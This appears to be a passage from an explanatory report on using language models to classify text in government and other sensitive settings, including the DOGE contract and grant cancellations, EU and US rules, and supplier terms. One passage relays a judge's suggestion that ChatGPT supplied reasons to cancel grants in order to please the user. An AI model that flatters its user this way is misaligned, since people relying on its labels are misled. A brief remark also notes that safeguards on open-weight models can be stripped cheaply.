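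A study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), did run a new check on similar labels. One of its authors labelled about 50 conversations per country, roughly 200 in all, without seeing the model's answers, and this was enough to reveal two problems. The model sorted 88% of the conversations correctly into work, coursework and personal use, but 15 of its roughly 23 errors were personal conversations labelled as work, so the share of work may be lower than such studies report. The model also used the "expressing" label too often, and the study treats its figure for that label as a "noisy upper bound".

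### Sorting the public's views

British government departments run hundreds of public consultations a year, and a few attract more than 100,000 responses. The government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. A model proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and the model then assigns the responses to the approved themes. The announcements about Consult don't make clear which model it uses.

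The tool was first used live on a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which received over 2,000 responses to six questions. According to UKAuthority, experts also went through the responses by hand and agreed with most of the tool's choices. The Incubator found that the disagreements had a negligible effect on the ranking of the themes. The UK Government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1.

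If precision and recall were equal, that score would mean about a quarter of the themes the tool assigned were wrong and it missed about a quarter of the right ones. These errors hardly changed the ranking, which can happen when false positives and false negatives are equally common for a theme and cancel out in its total.

The errors won't always cancel out. Suppose 600 people ask for a licensing scheme and 500 ask for a minimum age. If the tool misses a quarter of the first group without adding any false positives, and its errors for the second group balance, it will report 450 and 500 and rank the two requests in the wrong order. A consultation is also meant to do more than rank themes. If one surgeon points out a danger that nobody else has noticed, officials need to hear about it, but a theme with only one response is easy to drop from the list.

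Horton (2025) reports that Consult then sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, or roughly half a penny each. The review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the industry's regulator in England and Wales. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses is 1.6 seconds each. The experts can't have read them all, so they must have checked a sample or looked mainly at the themes. The UK Government had planned for this, saying in May 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response by hand. Officials would still review the themes and could search the responses on a dashboard. That seems a reasonable use of their time for a summary of public opinion, provided that the sample they check is random and large enough.

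Public Sector Executive reports that Consult matched two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. If each response had a single theme, Consult's average agreement with the two groups could be no higher than 77.5%, because it could match only one group on the 45% of responses where they disagreed. The 83% must therefore measure something easier to achieve, such as a match with either group or a partial match between lists of several themes.

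The estimated savings are also uncertain. The government says early tests suggested that Consult was 400 times cheaper than existing methods, and puts the current cost of analysing about 500 consultations a year at £20 million. An earlier official text, preserved in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)*, gave 700 to 800 consultations and £80 million. Public Sector Executive reports an expected saving of 75,000 days of work a year. If those days account for the £20 million, a day costs about £270. At that rate, the 22 hours of checking cost about £800, more than three times the £240 for the sorting, though the two together still cost only about £1,000.

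### "Munchable" contracts

In June 2025 ProPublica revealed that DOGE had used an AI tool to look for contracts to cancel at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides healthcare and other services to millions of former members of the armed forces. Sahil Lavingia, the software engineer who wrote the program, had no experience of government procurement or healthcare, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The model labelled the contracts that it classified as unnecessary "MUNCHABLE".

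ProPublica describes the models as "outdated and inexpensive". That description would fit small models of an earlier generation, but it doesn't identify the models used or give their price.

The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 tokens or a few pages, according to The Independent's *DOGE used flawed AI tool to ‘munch’ Veteran Affairs contracts, report claims*. The opening of a long contract may identify the parties and cite regulations without making clear what the supplier does. Cutting a document this short saves almost no money with current small models. At late-2026 list prices, Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth of a cent for 2,500 input tokens and one cent for 100,000.

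The tool also got the contracts' values badly wrong. It reported that more than a thousand were worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the spreadsheet by value would have seen the same figure repeated a thousand times. The department presumably had the real values on file, so the program could have looked them up instead of using a model to extract them from the text.

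The category was also hard to apply. Lavingia told the model to mark anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, which reprints ProPublica's analysis, includes the start of the prompt. The prompt made an exception for medical-record systems and for computer infrastructure that directly supports patient care. A hospital's internet connection could be classified either way under these instructions. The tool marked a contract for internet service as munchable, which ProPublica attributes to unclear and conflicting instructions. Lavingia lacked the knowledge to judge what patient care depends on, and the model couldn't supply it.

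"I'm sure mistakes were made," Lavingia told ProPublica. "Mistakes are always made." Every classifier makes mistakes, which is the reason to have someone check the results before acting on them.

It isn't clear how well anyone did so here. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 overall, but didn't say how many were on the tool's list. The cancelled contracts included some for gene-sequencing devices for cancer research and tools for improving nursing care, GIJN reports. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the department's "stonewalling" gave no reason to be confident that anyone had properly checked whether the contracts were wasteful. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and how they affected veterans, and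 wrote that DOGE's use of AI added to their unease, ProPublica reported.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a federal agency that pays for research, books and archives. In April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, were cancelled. Scholars' and writers' organisations sued, and the lawsuit produced an unusually detailed record of how DOGE chose which grants to cancel. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the process using emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

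President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other causes. For each grant awarded since January 2021, the endowment's staff rated the connection to those causes as low, medium, high or not applicable. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before.

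Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The model had to begin its answer with yes or no and add an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. McMahon refers to the model only as ChatGPT, so it isn't clear which version Fox used or whether it was a small one.

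The answers included these:

- ChatGPT linked a project to recover damaged ancient writings about Moses to DEI because it would give insight into Jewish thought.
- It said yes to a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and to a book about American women in Paris.
- It said yes to a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The explanation mentioned waste management and ended with the hashtag "#DEI".
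- It described a plan to digitise antique books with movable flaps as promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

The answers about the Uyghurs and the women in Paris are defensible because the question was very broad, and almost anything about an ethnic group, a religion or women "relates at all" to diversity. The answer about plastics makes no sense under any definition. The question was also broader than the president's order, which was about DEI programmes and not history books. It conflicted with the endowment's founding law too, in which Congress told the endowment to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities.

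McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible if Fox asked all the questions in one conversation. If he started a new one each time, ChatGPT could have inferred this only from the wording of the question, in which "at all" already encourages a yes.

The choice of grants also made the model's flags less reliable. Fox was looking for DEI in grants that knowledgeable people had already checked and found to have none, so true positives were bound to be rare. The court record cites a spreadsheet with 1,162 rows of these questions and answers. If the staff had overlooked 20 real cases among them, a model that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only 10% of the rest would still have produced 114 false positives, and about 85% of its flags would have been wrong.

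### Who reviewed the grants

Fox and Cavanaugh read the short descriptions but none of the applications. Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and put the results under headings such as "Craziest Grants". He combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings into a list of grants to cancel and gave it to Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, without telling him that a chatbot had written many of the explanations.

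On 1 April 2025 McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations made clear that they had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh both rejected his request. DOGE then sent the termination letters under McDonald's name. When lawyers later showed him some of the explanations, he agreed that they didn't support cancelling the grants.

About 1,477 grants ended up on the lists to cancel, and about 40 survived. With 97% of grants on those lists, ChatGPT's labels can't have made much difference to which ones DOGE kept. Cavanaugh and Fox had told the endowment's staff that they were looking for anything that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it concerned DEI, so more accurate labels would probably have saved few grants. The labels did provide a column of reasons, which made the list look like the product of a review.

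One of the cancellations cost Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, $60,000 in funding for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the antiquities trade. She says the endowment had required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it.

The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and that McDonald had made the final decision. It also argued that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not the government's. McMahon rejected this too, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as PBS reported. On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She permanently barred the government from carrying them out, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. A perfectly accurate classifier would not have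 changed that result, because DOGE would still have had no authority over the grants.

### What a larger model could have fixed

| | Model | What the model saw | What the label was for | Check against human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's study | GPT-5 mini, and GPT-5 for satisfaction | One message and up to ten before it | Statistics about all users | 149 public conversations |
| Consult | Unclear | Written responses | A summary of public opinion | All of the 2,000 Scottish responses; 22 hours of checking for 50,000 on water |
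| Veterans Affairs | "Outdated and inexpensive" models | First 10,000 characters of a contract | Finding contracts to cancel | None known |
| Humanities grants | ChatGPT, version unclear | A short description | Justifying cancellations | None known |

A larger model would probably have rejected the history of plastics and the books with flaps, because both errors came from misreading a short text. It might also have misread fewer contract values. But if a contract gave its value after the first 10,000 characters, the best any model could have done was report that it couldn't find the figure.

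Both an expensive model and human review were affordable in the grants case. If each question and description came to 250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the earlier price table, would label all 1,162 applications for less than $5. At the $20 an hour assumed earlier, having two people spend ten minutes each on every application would cost about $7,700, which is less than 0.01% of the money at stake.

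A more capable model doesn't help much when the category is vague. A better model would have known more about what hospitals need, but it would still have had to guess whether an internet connection "directly" supports patients, as Lavingia's prompt put it. It would also have had to guess what counts as "relate at all to DEI", and it might even have found more connections because it knows more about every subject. OpenAI's satisfaction label shows that a larger model achieves little when people can't agree on the right answer.

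Short tests would have exposed most of these problems. If Lavingia had shown 50 of the tool's labels to someone who ran a hospital, that person would probably have noticed the confusion about patient care within an hour. Fox didn't need to collect new labels, because the staff had already rated the grants. He could have run his question on grants from every rating and checked whether ChatGPT answered yes more often for those the staff had rated high. If it answered yes nearly as often for the others, the answers would have been useless for telling the high-rated grants from the rest.

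A test is useful only if someone is willing to act on the result, and that willingness may matter more than anything about the models. The endowment had expert ratings and an acting chairman who spotted the bad explanations in time, but DOGE overruled him. Consult's designers let officials change the themes before the model applied them, and nobody in that process seems to have wanted a particular answer.

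### What the case records leave out

Nobody has published an error rate for either of the DOGE tools. Reporters and judges rightly pick out the most striking mistakes, but a dozen absurd labels could come from a classifier that is wrong 2% or 60% of the time. We also can't tell from the records what people would have done without AI under the same deadline and instructions. Fox's keyword searches suggest that they might have done no better, since a search for "tribal" picks out a grant about Native American history just as surely as ChatGPT does.

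The four cases are weak evidence about small models in particular. Only OpenAI's study clearly identifies its models, and all four uses date from 2025, before Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were released. The cases are better evidence about how organisations set up and check this kind of work, which has probably changed less than the models.

These cases also can't establish how common such uses are, because of how each one came to light. OpenAI and the British government chose to publish their results, and an organisation whose test goes badly has less reason to do so. The DOGE cases became public against the wishes of the people responsible. The government didn't disclose at the time that AI had a role in choosing the veterans' contracts. In the grants case, it first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, with no mention of AI. ChatGPT's role emerged only after McMahon ordered a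 fuller search, which turned up about 3,700 more documents.

Most uses will never face a search like that. Over a thousand people and institutions lost grants within the same few days, and several large associations could afford to sue on their behalf. When a private company mislabels someone's job application or insurance claim, that person usually has no list of other victims, no spreadsheet to use as evidence and no way of knowing that a model was involved.

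## Laws, government rules and suppliers' terms for sensitive work

From 2 December 2027, a European city that uses a language model to flag possible benefit fraud will need to test the system, document it and have trained staff oversee it. EU law bases these duties on how the model is used, so they apply to small and large models alike. Other rules depend on what a model can do or on the supplier's contract, and these can differ greatly between small and large models.

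### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a fixed list of particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and public benefits. High-risk systems are legal, but the organisations that build and use them have extra duties.

Neither the size of the model nor the unpleasantness of the texts affects whether software is on the list. The list includes software that filters job applications, but not software that sorts extremist pamphlets for a historian.

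The act exempts some systems that do only a minor part of a listed job. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* gives the four grounds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing human judgement.
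- It prepares material for someone else's assessment.

One ground is enough for an exemption. For example, a model that translates benefit applications can be exempt. But the exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to assess things such as their reliability, behaviour or finances. The label "unlikely to repay" is profiling, unlike "about a parking permit".

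Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), promising that a person will make the final decision doesn't by itself change a system's risk class, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Companies often make this promise in response to worries about such systems, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that every high-risk system must have human oversight anyway.

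Splitting the job between models doesn't avoid the high-risk classification either. The Commission treats linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The cheap first model in such a cascade would therefore be part of a high-risk system, even if it passed every difficult case to a larger model.

A supplier can't rely on one line in its terms of service to keep a general-purpose system off the list. The European Commission would look at the whole presentation, including the sales material and examples. If the supplier clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses, a customer who puts the system to such a use anyway can take on the legal duties of a provider. Under the act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name.

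The guidelines were still a draft when the Commission invited comments until 23 July 2026, and the final version won't be binding. The duties have not started yet, because an amending regulation delayed them from 2 August 2026. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. Older systems are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

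### Private messages and automated decisions

Until then, people in the EU whose messages a model labels must rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws.

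Human review matters more under this rule than under the AI Act's list, but a cursory check may not be enough. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud flag could count as an automated decision if case workers almost always act on it.

Article 9 restricts the processing of data about health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and several other sensitive subjects. People mention these things in ordinary emails, so a program that sorts a million messages will probably process some sensitive data even if nobody intends it. The organisation running the program needs a specific legal ground to process that data.

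The same restriction makes it harder to test for bias. To learn whether a model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another, the tester has to know who belongs to each group. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that July's amending regulation extends the legal basis for some processing of this kind. The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, according to the compliance website Agent Liability EU, so organisations should check the current wording before relying on it.

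### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the people who operate them and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

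An agency could argue that a flag isn't the "principal basis" for refusing a claim if it only sends the claim to an investigator. Under the Commission's draft, the same flag would make the system high-risk because it exposes the claimant to extra scrutiny and delay.

The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, cities or private companies. It also came too late to help the scholars whose humanities grants DOGE was already cancelling.

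### Rules that depend on what a model can do

The AI Act has a separate set of rules for companies that develop general-purpose models. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model could cause harm on a large scale. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computation:

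training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ calculations, a fourteenth of the threshold. A model trained on the same text would reach the threshold at about 110 billion parameters.

Some of the small models on suppliers' price lists may therefore escape these duties, but outsiders can't check because suppliers don't publish the figures. The act's introductory text counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so a small model distilled from a large one (trained on its answers) may be closer to the threshold than its size suggests. The Commission can also impose the duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model similarly capable.

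Company policies instead rely on tests of what a model can do. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Because Haiku 5.5 is not among Anthropic's most capable models, the company tested its weapons-related ability less thoroughly, using only automated tests. In one test, Haiku predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and the high-end Mythos 5.1 did. It was poor at designing new sequences from those predictions, but the result shows that a cheap model can be unexpectedly good at a particular dangerous skill.

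None of these thresholds measures how many private messages a customer can sort for $100. The closest test is Anthropic's set of harmful computer tasks, some of which involve surveillance or collecting people's data without permission. However, those tasks are openly harmful, whereas in a labelling job the model receives one message and a list of labels, with no sign of whether a million more messages will follow.

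### What suppliers forbid and whom they exempt

A supplier's contract can forbid work that the law allows. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, employment and essential government services without human review. They also prohibit classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits tracking people's communications without their consent and rating their trustworthiness without consent or notice. These rules apply to both small and large models.

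Suppliers' terms for sensitive work are hard to enforce, because a supplier may see the texts and the labels but not what the customer does with them. For example, a company could use the label "angry" to give a customer faster help or to pick out an employee for dismissal.

Suppliers also make exceptions, such as looser filters for approved biologists and security professionals. OpenAI has run a scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February 2026. Such approval is narrow, so a virologist's permission to discuss dangerous viruses doesn't extend to rating job applicants.

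Government customers can get special versions of the models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. An agency using such a model to sort intercepted messages would have fewer messages left unlabelled because of refusals.

### The dispute over surveillance of Americans

Anthropic's contracts with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, still banned use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February.

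In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive argued that the law has fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

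The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two men may have meant different things by "surveillance". Intercepting Americans' calls without a warrant is generally illegal, but analysing records that the government has bought may not be. If that analysis is legal, a contract allowing any lawful use would permit it, but Anthropic's ban could still forbid it.

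On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department cancelled its contracts with the company. According to an appeals court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Anthropic's refusal prompted this. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, under two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Her order lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

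The government won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

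Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues against Anthropic that a military can't plan properly if it depends on a model whose supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That is a serious concern in the middle of an operation. However, Amodei says that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two bans had not held up the military's use of Claude, and he offered to help with a move to another supplier.

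A contractual ban is weak protection for people whose data the government holds, because it lasts only as long as the government keeps using that supplier. The two lawsuits are about how the government treated Anthropic, so neither is likely to settle how far the government may go in analysing data it has bought.

### The House report on Chinese models

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines must follow its licence, but no supplier monitors how they use it. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report focuses on where a model comes from, regardless of what the customer uses it for.

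The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the popularity of Chinese AI models to their price, easy customisation and strong performance, and lists routing support tickets among the everyday jobs AI models do. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant handling roughly 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on infrastructure in the United States. Bot Mutiny found no allegation that Airbnb or the other two companies examined had broken the law.

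The report is not law. Its authors want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They compare the situation to the case of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment spread through American networks because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company.

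The comparison is weaker for a simple labelling job than for a phone network. The committees say replacing a model can take months, which is plausible when a company has built it into many products. But a customer with a good set of gold labels and a short prompt could probably test and install a substitute in days. If the model runs locally, the texts also don't have to be sent to China.

Their warning that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss is more relevant. A hotel company sorting complaints about noise has little reason to worry, but a researcher sorting news about Taiwan should include plenty of that news in the test set and compare the labels with those of a model from another country.

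The committees also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This matters a great deal for hacking but less for monitoring people, because a model can label a message "critical of the government" with its safeguards in place.

### Dangerous skills and cheap volume

Anthropic's lighter hacking filters for Haiku 5.5 reflect the view that weaker models need fewer safeguards because they add little to what a capable criminal can already do. Strict filters would still hinder honest customers, such as a company sorting malware reports.

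Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, take the opposing view that some of the worst uses need no rare skill. In a brief supporting Anthropic, filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they argue that AI can process in moments data that would have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months. According to the brief, the US border agency already uses software to flag drivers whose travel patterns look suspicious, and the State Department uses AI to search social media for alleged terrorist sympathies.

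Small models could make it much cheaper to monitor private messages. Suppose a government wants to know which of 100 million private messages criticise it. Clerks earning $20 an hour and spending ten seconds on each message would cost about $5.6 million. At the list price and text length used earlier, Haiku 5.5 would cost about $5,500. If almost none of the messages were critical and the model wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, nearly two million innocent messages would come under suspicion. A less capable model could easily do more harm here because it would make more mistakes.

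Supporters of capability-based safeguards can reasonably reply that a filter looking at one message at a time can't distinguish this job from a newspaper's study of public opinion. Tighter limits on small models would burden every honest customer, and the government could avoid them by downloading an open-weight model. Supporters would say the better remedy is a law on what data the state may collect and how it may use it. The ACLU and CDT brief itself devotes many pages to the gaps in American privacy law.

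The strongest counterargument is that those laws may take years, and suppliers can see patterns that a single message doesn't show. An account that submits ten million private messages with the same prompt is easy to notice. Suppliers already ask biologists and security professionals to explain their work, so they could ask very large labelling customers what the labels are for. Such questions would inconvenience some ordinary shops and platforms and would miss anyone using an open-weight model, but they would make a supplier's existing ban on surveillance easier to enforce.

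It makes sense to base weapons filters on a model's capability, because one good answer to the wrong person could cause a disaster. But capability is a poor guide to whether a model is safe to use on a whole population's messages, because the harm then depends on the number of people affected, the error rate and what happens to those the model flags.

### A city looks for benefit fraud

Suppose an EU city receives 200,000 messages a year from residents about their benefits and wants a small model to flag possible fraud for investigators. Using Haiku 5.5 would cost about $11 a year. If 1% of the messages contain real signs of fraud, and the model finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the others, it will flag 1,800 messages correctly and 5,940 wrongly, so more than three-quarters of the flags will be false alarms.

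The system would almost certainly be high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's draft *Essential Services* describes a very similar system, which flags benefit applications for signs of fraud before a person investigates. It treats that system as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to credit scoring, according to the wording reproduced by SpringLex. The exemption for narrow tasks wouldn't apply either, because judging residents' honesty from their messages is profiling.

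The city could avoid these duties by using the model only to suggest which office should deal with an application, since the list doesn't cover that use. But if one of those offices is the fraud team, sending an application there amounts to flagging it.

Once the rules apply, the work would be divided like this:

| Task | Who must do it |
|---|---|
| Test accuracy and check for bias before use | The provider of the fraud-flagging system |
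| Write the technical documentation | The provider |
| Assess the effect on residents' rights | The city |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | The city, where it controls them |
| Review flags, with the power to overrule them | Trained city staff |
| Tell residents about the system and explain decisions | The city |
| Justify the choice of model | The provider |

If the city's own staff write the prompt and connect it to a general-purpose model, the city is probably the provider as well as the user. If the city buys a finished product, the seller is normally the provider. The company that made the underlying model would usually be responsible only for the model, unless it had presented the model as suitable for such work.

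The law requires a model accurate enough for its purpose, whatever its size. Price gives the city little reason to choose a small one, since Opus 5.5 would cost only about $440 a year. If Opus wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless messages instead of 3%, the city would avoid 1,980 false alarms for an extra $429, or about 22 cents each. The city would need to run a test on its own messages to find out whether Opus is that much better.

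The rules based on capability would hardly affect this decision, since filters for weapons research are irrelevant to messages about rent. The supplier's terms, however, could well prevent the project. It might fall under OpenAI's ban on classifying people by their behaviour or traits, or Anthropic's ban on rating trustworthiness. The city should ask the supplier for written confirmation of whether the project is allowed before starting. If the city ran an open-weight model instead, it would avoid those terms, but every legal duty would still apply.

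If the city started in December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties would not yet apply. The city might have until August 2030 to meet them, unless it changed the system's design significantly before then. Replacing a retired model could count as a significant change, and suppliers retire small models often. The GDPR would apply from the first day. The city would need a legal ground for reading about residents' illnesses, an assessment of the risks to their privacy, and investigators who really made up their own minds.

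An American city would face fewer rules written for AI, since M-25-21 covers only federal agencies. The Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires officials to offer a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare payments. But a resident could go through the hearing without learning that a model had flagged them as suspicious.
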